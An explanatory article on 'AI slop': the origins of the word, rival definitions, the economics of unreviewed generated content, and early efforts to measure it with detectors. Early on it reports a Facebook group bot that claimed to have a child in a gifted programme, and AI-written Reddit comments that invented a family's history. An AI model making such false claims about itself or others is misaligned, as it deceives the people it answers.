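# AI slop: why generated content that nobody checks is cheap to make and often poor in value

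## What counts as AI slop?

AI slop is a disparaging name for text, images, video, music and other material made with generative AI and released with little or no human judgment. Generative AI programs learn from large amounts of text, images or sound and produce new material from a short instruction, called a prompt. A user can type one sentence, get an essay, song or picture in seconds, and publish it without reading or looking at it.

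Probably the best-known example is "Shrimp Jesus", the photorealistic pictures of Christ merged with shrimp that spread across Facebook in 2024. The software developer Simon Willison, in *41 posts tagged "slop"* on his blog, noted that the pictures drew thousands of comments and likes, and wondered how many came from people. He also recorded an early example of slop as a reply. In June 2024 Facebook was testing a bot that answered questions in group discussions when nobody had replied within an hour, and in one education forum it posted that it had a child in New York City's programme for gifted pupils.

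Neither the pictures nor the bot's replies appear to have gone through human review, in which a person able to judge the output examines it before release and can change or stop it. The pictures are passive slop, meaning finished items that people come across, while the bot's replies are interactive slop, meaning unchecked answers that appear where people expected or wanted a person. Not everyone accepts that a chatbot's reply can be slop. In *Slop is the new spam*, which explained the word to readers of The Guardian in May 2024, Hern and Milmo (2024) distinguished slop from chatbots because slop is not interactive. They wrote that it mostly serves to look like human work, earn advertising money and steer search engines toward other sites. Three weeks later Willison applied the word to Facebook's bot, on the grounds that nobody had wanted or reviewed its text. His usage is more consistent,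 since a parent who reads about an invented child has much the same complaint as a viewer who stops at an invented photograph. Chatbots do raise a separate difficulty, because a company cannot have staff read every reply before it goes out and still save the labour that the bot was meant to save.

### History of the word

In the 1700s, "slop" meant soft mud, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). In the 1800s it came to mean food waste that farmers fed to pigs, and then rubbish in general. For *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, a study of how Reddit users talk about slop, Li and Banks (2026) searched archives of the anonymous forum 4chan and found the earliest post with the word in February 2010. Over the following decade, forum users applied it to films and other entertainment they found lazy and all alike. They began using it for AI pictures once text-to-image programs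 such as DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, an unsigned literature review, traces the AI sense back to at least 2022.

The word "slop" reached the wider public in 2024. In *Word: Slop*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2024) collected early citations, including a Rolling Stone article from that January which explained "synthetic information" as a fancy term for AI-generated slop. On 7 May, a poet and technologist who posts as "deepfates" wrote that "slop" was becoming the name for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Willison (2024) took up the comparison the next day in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, and The Guardian and The New York Times soon quoted him. He told The Guardian that a name would help people see publishing such content as bad behaviour, because before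 "spam" caught on, it was not clear to everyone that sending unwanted marketing messages was wrong. Cambridge Dictionary added an AI sense in June 2025, as Li and Banks record, and Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year that December.

### Rival definitions

People who define AI slop disagree about what is wrong with it. Some object to the item itself because it is ugly, empty or wrong, while others object to the sender passing along something that nobody had looked at to somebody who had not asked for it. MINT Research observes that the dictionary and Willison already disagree on this point. Later writers have not resolved the disagreement.

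Merriam-Webster defines slop as "digital content of low quality" that someone makes with AI, usually in quantity. Readers can apply this definition by looking only at the content itself, but it doesn't set a standard of quality, and their verdicts vary. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that people sometimes mistake human prose for slop and that some generated prose does not read as slop. The definition will also cover less each year as generative models improve, even if nobody starts checking their output.

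Willison's short definition of slop is AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". In May 2024 he described it as content "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", and argued that not all AI content is slop, just as not all promotional content is spam. Willison is enthusiastic about language models as tools, but he finds it rude to share their unreviewed output with other people. His example was a Microsoft travel guide, AI-generated by his account, that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom MINT Research quotes, is harsher. He describes sharing unreviewed output as an attempt to coerce "a stranger into unpaid labour", because the recipient has to do the evaluating that the sender skipped.

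Willison has not kept strictly to his own conditions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum for debate, to measure whether the comments could change people's minds. One comment described the immigration history and voting record of a family that did not exist. The researchers read the comments before posting them, but Willison still called the affair "grade A slop" in a later version of his log, *40 posts tagged "slop"*, because the forum had neither asked for the comments nor known what they were. He based that verdict on secrecy instead of missing review, and used this way, the word starts to cover deception in general.

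In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that any formal definition will cleanly separate slop from everything else. They instead propose a family resemblance, a set of features that most slop shares, though no example needs all of them.

- *Superficial competence.* The item looks as if it took skill, and there is little substance, craft or intention to communicate underneath. An office memo with perfect grammar can qualify, and so can Shrimp Jesus, which is at least photorealistic.
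- *Asymmetric effort.* A casual prompt yields what would otherwise have taken real work. Kommers and colleagues allow that a maker may still try many prompts to get a particular effect.
- *Mass producibility.* The item belongs to a system for making and spreading such things at scale, even where one given item has an audience of one.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop (2026)*, a study of software developers' complaints, uses the same features to distinguish slop from hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from a model. A code contribution that contains no false statements can still waste its reader's time.

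Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University, offer the most developed definition. *What's AI Slop?* (Solove, 2026) quotes their provisional wording, which describes slop as the output of a generative system "produced with little exertion that asymmetrically burdens recipients" and that tends to degrade cultural domains. They examine creativity, research and work, according to the abstract in The Living Library. All three parts of the definition (negligible exertion, asymmetrical imposition and domain degradation) come in degrees, so an item can be more or less sloppy. Silbey and Hartzog describe several ways slop harms a field. It floods the field and makes the work that people want harder to find. It devalues effort, because shortcuts spread and those who carry the burden grow resentful and stop assuming that others are sincere. It also brings errors into the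 information the field depends on.

This account deliberately leaves out quality. As ComplexDiscovery explains in an article on the proposal, a quality test would count every clumsy first draft as slop but not a polished report that nobody takes responsibility for. Silbey and Hartzog also want to spare useful automation, such as AI-generated earthquake alerts and low-stakes live translation. These take negligible effort and recipients do bear the consequences of errors, but the field does not get worse and may improve. In such cases, the verdict depends entirely on domain degradation, which is the hardest part of the test to observe. A recipient knows within minutes that she is doing the sender's work, but judging whether a field has declined means looking at thousands of items over years.

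Under a one-line definition that circulated on the social network Bluesky in March 2026, and that Willison reposted, slop is content that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce. People could at least measure that, but the definition would include even an excellent automatic translation of an hour's lecture, which takes an hour to listen to and almost no effort to produce.

### How ordinary users employ the word

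Li and Banks studied what people who see AI slop in their feeds mean by the term. They collected 516 posts and comments containing "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, written between January 2023 and early October 2025. Some of the forums cover AI mishaps in general, and the others cover TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. Li labeled each distinct idea, looked at the linked images and videos for context, and grouped the labels into themes. Banks then checked the labels and themes against the data, and the two revised them together.

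Faults in the content were by far the most common theme, with a count of 305. (A post could express several ideas, so the counts overlap.) Within that theme, the most common complaints, at 108, were about visual errors such as fused bodies, distorted faces and an exit sign that read "expror". Moral complaints came next at 92, many of them about videos of animals in distress, followed by complaints about plots that made no sense and plain falsehoods. Complaints about the platforms that kept promoting such material reached 110. Resistance to slop, which people expressed by assigning blame or describing attempts to avoid it, reached 103. Entertainment was the smallest theme, at 80, and consisted mostly of people expressing enjoyment.

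Only 35 of the labelled ideas were objections to where the content came from, as when a poster liked the message of a picture but asked whether a human artist could redraw it. So Reddit users mostly call a thing slop because of what they see in it, and on this point they are closer to the dictionary than to Willison or the law professors. But they don't use the word consistently. One praised a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI slop", which is a contradiction if slop has to be low quality. Li and Banks include the disagreement in their definition of slop as AI-generated content that audiences contest, "characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". Platform logics here means things like recommendation systems and payment for views.

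This result depends heavily on the method. A search for the exact phrase finds people who already use it, and forums about video and images contain little about memos, journal submissions or code. Li and Banks offer the definition for visual slop only. They also expect some of the faults to fade as the tools improve, and the misspelt exit sign is the obvious candidate. *"AI Slop" and the Information Ecosystem*, a report from Columbia University's Institute for Global Politics, gives some support to their inclusion of the platform. It describes a meeting where researchers, journalists and platform representatives discussed, among other questions, whether slop is a type of content, an aesthetic, or an outcome of platform incentives, and leaned toward seeing it as a spectrum.

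### Five cases

Everyone's definition of AI slop covers Shrimp Jesus, but the definitions disagree about harder cases. For example, a hobbyist might post one picture to a group for AI art, or an employee might generate a report that a manager asked for and forward it unread. An earthquake alert might go out automatically when instruments detect shaking. A support bot might answer customers on a company's website, or an editor might check and rewrite an article that a model drafted.

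| Case | Low quality, usually in quantity (the dictionary) | Unrequested and unreviewed (Willison's test) | Superficially competent, low in effort, mass-producible (the family resemblance) | Low in effort, burdensome, damaging to a field (the law professors' test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's image | Only if it is poor, and one item fits badly | No: the group came for such pictures | Partly | Barely: little effort, but little burden |
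| Polished report its sender never read | No, if it reads well | Half: unreviewed, but requested | Yes, if the polish hides a lack of substance | Yes |
| Automatic earthquake alert | No | No: unreviewed, but wanted | No: there is substance in it | No: the field may improve |
| Company's support bot | Depends on its answers | Depends on whether customers wanted a person | Partly: fluent and cheap, but it serves one customer at a time | Depends on how much work it leaves to customers |
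| Edited article drafted with AI | No, if it is good | No | Mostly no: editing adds effort and substance | No |

The unread report is the hardest case to classify. The dictionary definition excludes it if the prose is good. Willison's definition only partly covers it, because the manager did request a report. We could say that the manager requested a report somebody had thought about and received something else, but then "unrequested" would just mean "unreviewed". Silbey and Hartzog's definition covers the case directly, because it is based on what the sender put in and who makes up the difference.

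Generated text isn't necessarily slop just because nobody reads it before it goes out. Earthquake alerts, for example, are sent without review because the shaking would arrive before an official could read them. People apply their judgment earlier, when they choose what the system measures, set the threshold for a warning and test the system against past earthquakes. A support bot may have had similar preparation or none, so knowing that something is a support bot isn't enough to tell whether its replies are slop.

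The edited article isn't slop under any definition in the table, so using AI is not enough to make something slop. The boundary is blurry in practice because, as MINT Research notes, much online material mixes model output with human revision, and outsiders can rarely see how much effort went into it. The hobbyist's image comes closest to being slop under the family resemblance definition, because Kommers and colleagues describe how content is made and how it looks, but say little about whether the recipient minds it.

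### Objections to the term

Francesco D'Isa, an Italian writer, objects in The Philosophical Salon that most of what people have ever made was slop. Roman workshops turned out standard Aphrodites for villas and baths. Painters of ex-votos, small panels that gave thanks for a rescue, repeated one formula of peril, divine help and a written note. Travellers on the Grand Tour took home near-identical views of Venice. Museums hold the few thousand works that survived, so a critic who compares them with the average product of an image model is comparing the best human work with ordinary machine output. D'Isa also accuses critics of a double standard, since they treat a cliché as convention when it comes from an artist but as corruption when it comes from a machine.

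MINT Research replies that the hack writers of eighteenth-century Grub Street still had to pay for paper, typesetting and distribution, while generating another item costs next to nothing and its maker can tailor it to whoever will click on it. This difference is real and affects how much damage slop can do, but it doesn't show that a generated picture is any worse than a souvenir. D'Isa is largely right about quality, and the history he recounts is a good reason not to define slop by its mediocrity.

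D'Isa supplies half of a better answer when he writes that art in any age is a matter of selection. He also discloses that he used a generative model to help with his English, and asks whether this makes his essay slop. It does not, because he decided what the essay should say and published it as his own view. Even the dullest ex-voto was handled and seen by somebody. Generated content can reach millions of people before anyone has examined it, which was far less true of any earlier kind of bad art.

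Another complaint is that the word "slop" lumps unlike things together. The computer scientist Manoel Horta Ribeiro, quoted in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, would drop the term. He argues that silly AI videos succeed because their makers understand short-form video very well, and that content farming is older than generative AI. In his view, people who say "AI slop" repeat the mistake of those who blamed "the algorithm" for what particular people and incentives had done. Cybernetic Forests' *Slop Infrastructures 1 & 2* describes the word as a "thought-terminating cliche" because declaring an AI image slop ends the conversation, though its writer still finds slop worth considering. Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American, thinks most AI output deserves the insult but worries that people who dismiss all of it will miss the minority worth keeping.

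More careful use of the word "slop" would answer part of Horta Ribeiro's objection. MINT Research borrows an approach from the philosopher A. W. Eaton, who asked participants in the debate over pornography to separate which material they meant, what harm they thought it did, and what anyone should do about it. In ordinary use, "slop" combines all three. Horta Ribeiro's point about misplaced blame applies most to definitions based on the technology, and less to those based on someone's failure to check the output. But part of his objection applies to any definition. A content farm that posts fake photographs for advertising money and an employee who forwards an unread report have different motives and burden different people, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

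Other writers disagree about how broadly to apply the word. The marketing writer Seth Godin, in *AI slop* (Seth's Blog, 2026), applies it to a 400-page science-fiction novel whose author boasted of using no AI. He wants people to ask who approved a work instead of who made it. The journalist Ryan Broderick, whom Willison quotes, extended the word to Taylor Swift's many alternate versions of her songs. Pepi, in *Toward Slop Materialism*, wants to keep the term "AI slop" tied to generative AI. Godin's question about approval is the more useful one, but Pepi has the stronger case on scope, because the bad novelist at least read his own work.

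The fullest academic exchange concerns whether slop has value. In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) attack the account given by Kommers and colleagues, who both describe and defend slop. Kommers and colleagues argue that slop supplies content that people want and human makers cannot provide. They also argue that critics may come to value it as they came to value some kitsch, the cheap and sentimental popular art that the critic Clement Greenberg scorned in 1939. Norman Rockwell, one of Greenberg's targets, now has his own museum.

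Kommers and colleagues illustrate the demand for slop with a child who would love a video of his own father dancing in his underwear. Nishal and colleagues reply that this hardly fits the proposed definition of slop, since nobody is flooding a feed and the child has a clear joke to tell. They also reject the idea that one child's private amusement amounts to a social function, and add that the example ignores the father's say in the matter. They object to the argument from kitsch because, if critics' past mistakes were a reason to defend slop, they would be just as good a reason to defend spam and clickbait. Kitsch won its defenders partly because people could discuss the same objects for years, whereas a video made for one viewer gives them little to discuss. Nishal and colleagues also hold that platforms create much of the demand, and that the near-zero price to the prompter leaves out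 the effects on others, namely energy use, loss of privacy, political manipulation and the growing power of large technology companies.

The charge of inconsistency is only partly right. Kommers and colleagues require that slop be easy to mass-produce and say outright that many items may be personal ones, and a family-resemblance definition can include items that lack a feature. The father's video can therefore count as slop, but it is an odd example on which to base a defence of all the rest, most of which were made for no one in particular. The reply about kitsch is stronger, because it identifies conditions that let some low art recover its reputation and raises the question of whether slop meets them. None of this affects Willison's definition or the one from Silbey and Hartzog, since neither depends on satisfying preferences. It does show how much depends on whether an item stays with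 the person who prompted it.

### A working definition

From here on, AI slop means generated content that someone releases with little or no human judgment about whether it is accurate, useful or good enough for the people who will receive it. A video that stays within the family is not slop, because nobody has released it. An edited article is not slop either, nor is the picture a hobbyist posts after choosing the best of twenty, because someone judged the content before releasing it. A report that someone sends without reading is slop, even if it is well written and a manager asked for it.

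Human review is the most obvious way to exercise this judgment, but design and testing can supply it too, so the earthquake alert is not slop. Someone who studies which pictures earn the most likes and then automates their production also exercises a kind of judgment, but it concerns his own income rather than what the recipient gets, so Shrimp Jesus still counts as slop. The Zurich comments are a borderline case, because people did read them, and their fault is better described as deceit.

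Slop is hard to count under this definition because an outsider usually cannot tell whether anyone checked something before it was published. Researchers therefore tend to count something close to slop, such as everything that appears to be AI-generated or everything that looks bad. The advantage of leaving quality out of the definition is that researchers can test whether unchecked output is poor, and whether it has stopped being so.

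## Why is it so cheap to make, and who earns from it?

Generating one more article or picture often costs a few cents, while paying a person to check it costs dollars. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, describe a generative model as a fixed cost. Its developer spends heavily to build and train it, and after that each extra output costs close to nothing. Books, songs and software have been cheap to copy for decades, and generative models have made it cheap to produce things that look new.

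### The producer's sums

Someone who earns money from views can work out the profit on one item like this:

Profit per item = (views × revenue per 1,000 views ÷ 1,000) − generation cost − (review time × hourly pay)

Views are the number of times people see the item. Revenue per 1,000 views is what the producer receives after the platform or advertising network takes its share. Generation cost is what it costs to produce one more item with a model, before anyone checks it. Review time is the hours a person spends checking the item, and hourly pay is what that person costs per hour.

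Suppose an article costs 1 cent to generate and earns $5 per 1,000 views, or half a cent per view. Paying a reviewer $40 an hour to spend 15 minutes on it adds $10. The article breaks even at 2 views without review and at 2,002 views with it. If articles average 100 views each, 1,000 unreviewed ones make a profit of $490 and 1,000 reviewed ones lose $9,510. Cheaper models would hardly change this, since even with free generation a reviewed article would need 2,000 views to break even.

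A heavily illustrated page costs more than one cent to make. In March 2026 the advertising-verification company DoubleVerify described AutoBait, a network of over 200 websites whose operators had left their prompts exposed in the sites' code. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, put the cost at 4 cents a slide. Some articles had 56 slides, which brings the cost to $2.24 each. At $5 per 1,000 views, such an article needs 448 views to pay for itself. It needs 2,448 if somebody also spends a quarter of an hour on it, about the time it takes just to read 56 paragraphs of 50 to 70 words.

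Revenue varies a lot too. The Institute of Global Politics cites reported YouTube rates of about $1 per 1,000 views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States. Advertisers pay these rates, so creators get less. Instagram seems to pay far less. Its owner, Meta, doesn't publish rates, but several influencers gave the journalist Thomas figures of around $100 to $120 per million views for *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich*. The table changes only the revenue and keeps the other numbers from the example.

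| Revenue per 1,000 views | Views to break even, no review | Views to break even, $10 of review |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2 | 2,002 |
| $1 | 10 | 10,010 |
| 10 to 12 cents | 83 to 100 | about 83,000 to 100,000 |

Review pays when it adds more revenue than it costs. In the example, it has to bring in 2,000 extra views to cover its cost. If it raised views by a fifth, it would be worth doing only for articles likely to get more than 10,000 views without review. Review might also raise the revenue per view, or save the producer from a ban or a lawsuit.

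Publishers who can afford review don't necessarily gain from it. An article with a million views earns $5,000, which is easily enough to pay an editor. But advertisers pay when the advertisement loads, before the reader finds out that the article is nonsense. A publisher who depends on subscriptions has more to gain from review, because disappointed readers cancel. McGurk and Khachaturov expect AI to push down the price of human work most where output is standardized, buyers accept "good enough" and quality is cheap to review. Slop producers can skip review even when it is cheap, because most of their errors lose them no money.

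### How a few hits pay for the failures

Views can be very uneven even when the average is 100 per article. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 unreviewed articles get no views and one gets 100,000. The producer still makes a $490 profit, because generating all 1,000 cost only $10. The producer could afford to review just the successful one, but nobody knows beforehand which one it will be.

Social networks and news feeds find the popular posts for the producer. Their ranking systems estimate how likely people are to click, watch, like or comment, and show a post to more people if the first viewers respond. The audience therefore does the sorting that an editor would otherwise do before publication. *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, compares producers who rely on this to a hacker who tries every possible PIN until one works. It gives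 the example of a short video, viewed 362 million times, of a creature in a shopping mall that turns into a spider and then a giraffe.

Thomas followed one Instagram account, FutureRiderUS, through the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. It had been posting AI videos of a motorcycle in futuristic landscapes, which usually got 20,000 to 30,000 views. When the fires started, its owner posted a burning Hollywood sign, which got a million views. A video of firefighters rescuing baby animals then got 23 million. When interest in the firefighters faded, the owner tried animals fleeing alone instead. The most popular video was full of mistakes, such as smoke coming from under the jacket of a man cradling an owl, but they don't seem to have reduced its views.

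Seven posts from about 24 hours had roughly 94 million views in total. At the rates Thomas heard, those views are worth $9,400 to $11,300. The account then posted about Gaza as talk of a ceasefire spread, and that post had fewer than 10,000 views after nearly a day. A few hours later, the owner shared a post showing a bear eating honey.

Some widely viewed videos earn their makers very little. The Institute of Global Politics describes a teenager in Burkina Faso who made videos on his phone. He started with motivational clips, then showed a man turning into a snake, whales raining from the sky and lions attacking pedestrians in Paris. In December 2025 he switched to fake breaking news. His report of a coup in France earned him €7, although it spread so far that President Macron denounced it.

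### From a title to an advertising payment

AutoBait shows how little a person has to do once such a system exists. Nagornov and colleagues reprint the exposed code, which works roughly as follows.

1. The system takes a title, a number of slides and a length for the introduction.
2. A language model writes the article as a list. Each slide gets a literal headline of four to seven words, such as "A sore that won't heal", and a paragraph written to provoke fear, anger, shock or relief. The most shocking slides go first.
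3. The model turns each slide into a description of a photograph. For a rash or a mole, the prompt demands a close-up that fills at least 60 percent of the frame's width. Any people should look tired or upset and avoid eye contact, and the picture should look like an accidental phone snapshot.
4. An image model called Flux 1.1 Pro produces the picture.
5. The finished page goes up on one of the network's sites, each of which looks like an independent lifestyle blog.
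6. Visitors click through the slides. Each slide can carry eight banners, which refresh every few seconds, and advertisers pay for the times their banners appear.

Someone who looks at ten slides sees at least 80 advertisements. If the operators received $1 per 1,000 advertisements (an assumed figure), that visitor would earn them 8 cents, and 28 such visitors would cover the cost of even the longest page. Nagornov and colleagues report tens of millions of advertisement impressions but no revenue. DoubleVerify also sells protection against such sites, so it benefits from making them look like a serious threat, though anyone can read the prompts.

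The prompts include many instructions about tone and almost none about accuracy. The article prompt requires an exact number of distinct warning signs, whether or not a disease has that many, and also requires something readers have not heard before. For an article on skin cancer, this is practically an instruction to make things up. The trivia quiz prompt does require accurate questions, but it specifies three answers to each and then allows the correct one to be number 0, 1, 2 or 3, which makes four, so it seems that nobody had even checked the instructions carefully.

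Nagornov and colleagues do not explain how AutoBait chose its titles or attracted visitors. Other networks buy their visitors. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports on operators who run advertisements with AI-generated women and send anyone who clicks to "made for advertising" (MFA) sites, whose pages are packed with other companies' advertisements. These operators profit only if they earn more from each visitor than they paid for the click, so the formula should include that cost whenever a platform does not supply the audience for free.

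### The French news sites

The largest documented group of slop sites is in French. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the news site Next, began noticing unfamiliar news sites in early 2024 and had identified about 75 as AI-generated by May. The Institute of Global Politics cites his later figure of more than 8,300. GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a more recent press release from a publishers' association, gives nearly 15,000. Some of the increase presumably comes from Manach searching harder.

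Most of the operators are specialists in search engine optimisation, the craft of getting pages to rank high in search results. Waugh (2025) reports in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* that they try to get articles into Google Discover, a personalised feed that people see on their phones. When a reader taps on a headline, the site shows advertisements placed by Google's AdSense service, and the site's owner gets a share of the money. Manach calls Discover a "cash machine" from which operators can hope to make thousands a day.

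Many of the articles are translations of real journalism, or paraphrases that keep the site from being accused of duplicate content, according to *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). Others are false, including a story recommended by Discover that claimed French banknotes would cease to exist.

Some operators instead sell backlinks, which are links that raise other websites in search results. A backlink can be worth money even if no human reads the page it is on, so the formula does not apply to these sites, and their owners have even less reason to review anything.

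The audience here is also concentrated on a few sites. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) used a panel of 20,000 internet users to measure sites that had appeared among Discover's top recommendations. In October 2025, 87 percent of the sites panelists visited drew fewer than 250,000 people a month, while 3 percent drew over 2 million. Visitors spent an average of 25 seconds on a page, compared with 68 seconds on ordinary news sites, but that is still long enough for the advertisements to load. Ownership is concentrated as well. Jordaan reports that fewer than 300 operators launched over 75 percent of the sites Manach has found.

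According to Manach, two of them made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. He attributes this to Google's system treating the long time people spent on a deceptive article as a sign that they liked it, when they were picking it apart and writing complaints. Feeds that rank by engagement are prone to this mistake because anger and confusion also keep people on a page.

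Google told Waugh that its systems keep the "vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. Manach classifies almost 20 percent of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most in the summer of 2025 as AI-generated. Both statements could be true, because a filter can stop most of a very large supply and still let through enough to fill a fifth of that list. Also, Google's rules target content made to manipulate rankings, whether or not a machine wrote it, so an AI-generated site doesn't necessarily break them.

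### Why so much of it targets Americans

Advertisers pay more to reach Americans, while making the content costs less almost anywhere else. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* describes an Indian influencer, Gyan Abhishek, scrolling through AI-generated pictures of starving people and giant mushroom houses and explaining in Hindi how to earn money from pages that post them. He praises one page because its traffic comes mainly from the United States, so even a modest number of views brings in good money.

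Wages matter because many of these accounts are not fully automated. In its guide, FutureRiderUS tells buyers to spend no more than 30 minutes on a video, and the demonstration takes seven. Seven minutes of work costs $4.67 at $40 an hour and 23 cents at $2 an hour. At Instagram's reported rates, a creator needs about 39,000 to 47,000 views to cover that cost at the higher wage and roughly 2,000 at the lower.

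Platforms have not opened their payment schemes to every country, and the Institute of Global Politics notes that some creators recommend using a virtual private network, which can hide a user's location, to open accounts from Europe or North America. In November 2025, a new feature on X showed where accounts were based. 404 Media's *America’s Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* lists a "MAGA Nadine" in Morocco and an "Ivanka News" in Nigeria, and puts almost all the blame on the platforms' payment schemes. Money is a likely motive for many such accounts, but an account's location alone can't rule out political motives.

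### Earnings and boasts

Many of the published figures come from people who sell courses or recruit other creators, and who want the work to look lucrative. FutureRiderUS advertised its $19.99 course as "Earn $5000 a Month with Viral Videos". At the rates Thomas heard, a buyer would need 42 to 50 million views every month to earn that much from Instagram. Thomas bought the course, which consisted of a ten-page document evidently written by ChatGPT and a recording of somebody's phone screen. Each sale earns the seller as much as about 170,000 to 200,000 views would. The teenager in Burkina Faso also started teaching, at about €10 an hour, and earned more from one lesson than from his fake coup video.

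Abhishek's claim that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes also comes from a tutorial. *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month* (Michelle, 2026) profiles a man in Mississippi who uses AI to help write fictional posts meant to spark outrage. The income in the headline is his own claim.

On TikTok Shop, creators earn a commission when viewers buy a product. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes Harry Chang, who said one video for the supplement brand Rosabella had made him $67,420. He had copied the script from another account and used AI-generated women to deliver it. The video got 1.3 million views, so if his figure is right, he made about $52 per 1,000 views, around ten times the rate in the worked example.

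Commissions could plausibly pay that well, but Chang teaches others to make such videos, and Rosabella's founder was recruiting more creators when he said that the brand had paid them over $400,000 in a month. Both may have had a reason to make the work sound lucrative. A job advertisement, which is better evidence of how the business works, asked for ten AI videos a day from preset scripts. A competitor has sued the brand's owner over unfounded health claims made by AI-generated doctors. The owner replies that the complaint contains no facts showing that the owner induced the videos.

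Outsiders have produced a few estimates. Digiday reports DoubleVerify's guess that one network of "girlfriend" sites could take in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, before costs. Thomas cites earlier reporting that Facebook paid a few hundred dollars for single AI images that went viral. Together with Manach's two millionaires, these cases show that some people earn substantial money from slop. The typical producer may well earn nothing, but these cases are weak evidence of typical earnings because people who earn nothing rarely make tutorials about it.

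### Which costs fell and which did not

Axios (2026) dates the spam economy back more than three decades. Email spammers paid almost nothing to send each extra message, but they tended to send everyone the same text, which made it easier to filter. Content farms published a different article each time but had to pay writers. At $5 per 1,000 views, an article needed 2,000 views to cover a $10 writer's fee, the same number needed to cover $10 of review today. A generative model removes the writer's fee and most of the cost of illustration, voice-over and translation. Some French operators told Manach that their home market was overcrowded and they had started looking abroad.

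Getting people to find a site is still difficult. WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* interviews Nebojša Vujinović, who learned early on that a search for "house music" lists older and bigger sites above a new one. He began buying established websites that already appeared in search results. When a reporter at 404 Media set up an automated news site, it published dozens of articles in a week without any effort from him. He also found a large industry of middlemen who had been using tricks to try to game Google Search for over a decade.

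Readers don't have more time either, and each new item competes for it. If ten times as many articles shared the same audience, the average article in the worked example would get 10 views instead of 100. An unreviewed article would then make 4 cents instead of 49, and a reviewed one would lose $9.96. Competition reduces the profits from slop, but it also makes careful work harder to pay for.

### The platforms' share

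Platforms make money from cheap content for much the same reason its producers do. Google estimates that site owners receive about 68 percent of what advertisers spend through it, according to AdExchanger's *Google AdSense Changes Publisher Payouts; The Costs (And Gains) Of Generative AI*. That leaves Google roughly 32 cents of each dollar, whether the page is good or bad. Instagram can show more advertisements the longer people stay, and it passes on only part of the revenue. Thomas calls the arrangement a win for both the creator and the platform, at least in the short term.

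Payment schemes can also directly encourage people to post more. A 404 Media investigation, summarized by Gizmodo, found that people in countries such as Pakistan and Indonesia posted dozens of images a day, partly because accounts that post consistently can be invited to join Facebook's bonus programme. Creators are paid for the posts that succeed and cover the cost of the rest themselves.

A platform that generates its own content does not have to share revenue with creators. Meta has launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, and in October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that AI content would define the next era of social media, after the eras of content from friends and from professional creators. But a platform that generates content has to pay for the computing itself. Computing for OpenAI's short-lived Sora video app cost roughly $1 million a day, according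 to the Institute of Global Politics.

Platforms have reasons to limit slop. They spend money fighting organized spammers, and advertisers may leave if their banners keep appearing beside it. YouTube has stopped paying for AI-generated music (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). But a platform collects the advertising money from slop the same day, while users who tire of it may take years to leave, and it will be hard to prove why they left.

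## How much of it is there, and do people want it?

Generative models now write about half of the new English-language articles on the web, and on busy days they produce over half of the songs uploaded to the streaming service Deezer. Much less of this reaches readers and listeners. About 14 percent of the articles in Google's results were AI-generated in mid-2025. AI songs get 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams, and most of those streams are fake. The few YouTube feeds that anyone has examined contained a larger share of AI content, from 21 percent to over 40 percent.

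Researchers can rarely tell whether anyone checked an item, so nearly all of these figures cover AI-generated content in general, including a lot that isn't slop.

### How detectors distort a count

Most counts rely on a detector, which is software that estimates whether a generative model made something. Detectors miss some generated items and wrongly flag some human ones, so the share they report differs from the true share:

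Reported share = (true share × catch rate) + (human share × false positive rate)

A detector's catch rate is the fraction of generated items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the fraction of human items that it flags by mistake. Suppose 10 percent of items are generated, and the detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of human work. It flags 11.3 percent of all items, of which 9.5 points are generated work and 1.8 points are human work. That total is close to the true 10 percent, but about one in six of the flagged items is human. If half of all items are generated, the same detector flags 48.5 percent, and only about one flagged item in 50 is human.

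Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

True share = (reported share − false positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false positive rate)

Detectors' error rates depend on the text and on how strict the detector is. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) cites a benchmark on which cutting the false positive rate of Binoculars, an open-source detector, from 5 to 1 percent raised the share of generated text it missed from 20 to 27 percent. The paper's own system flagged a website from 2014 that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to mistake text that appears many times in models' training data for generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that Binoculars caught only 15 percent of the generated non-English text in a multilingual test.

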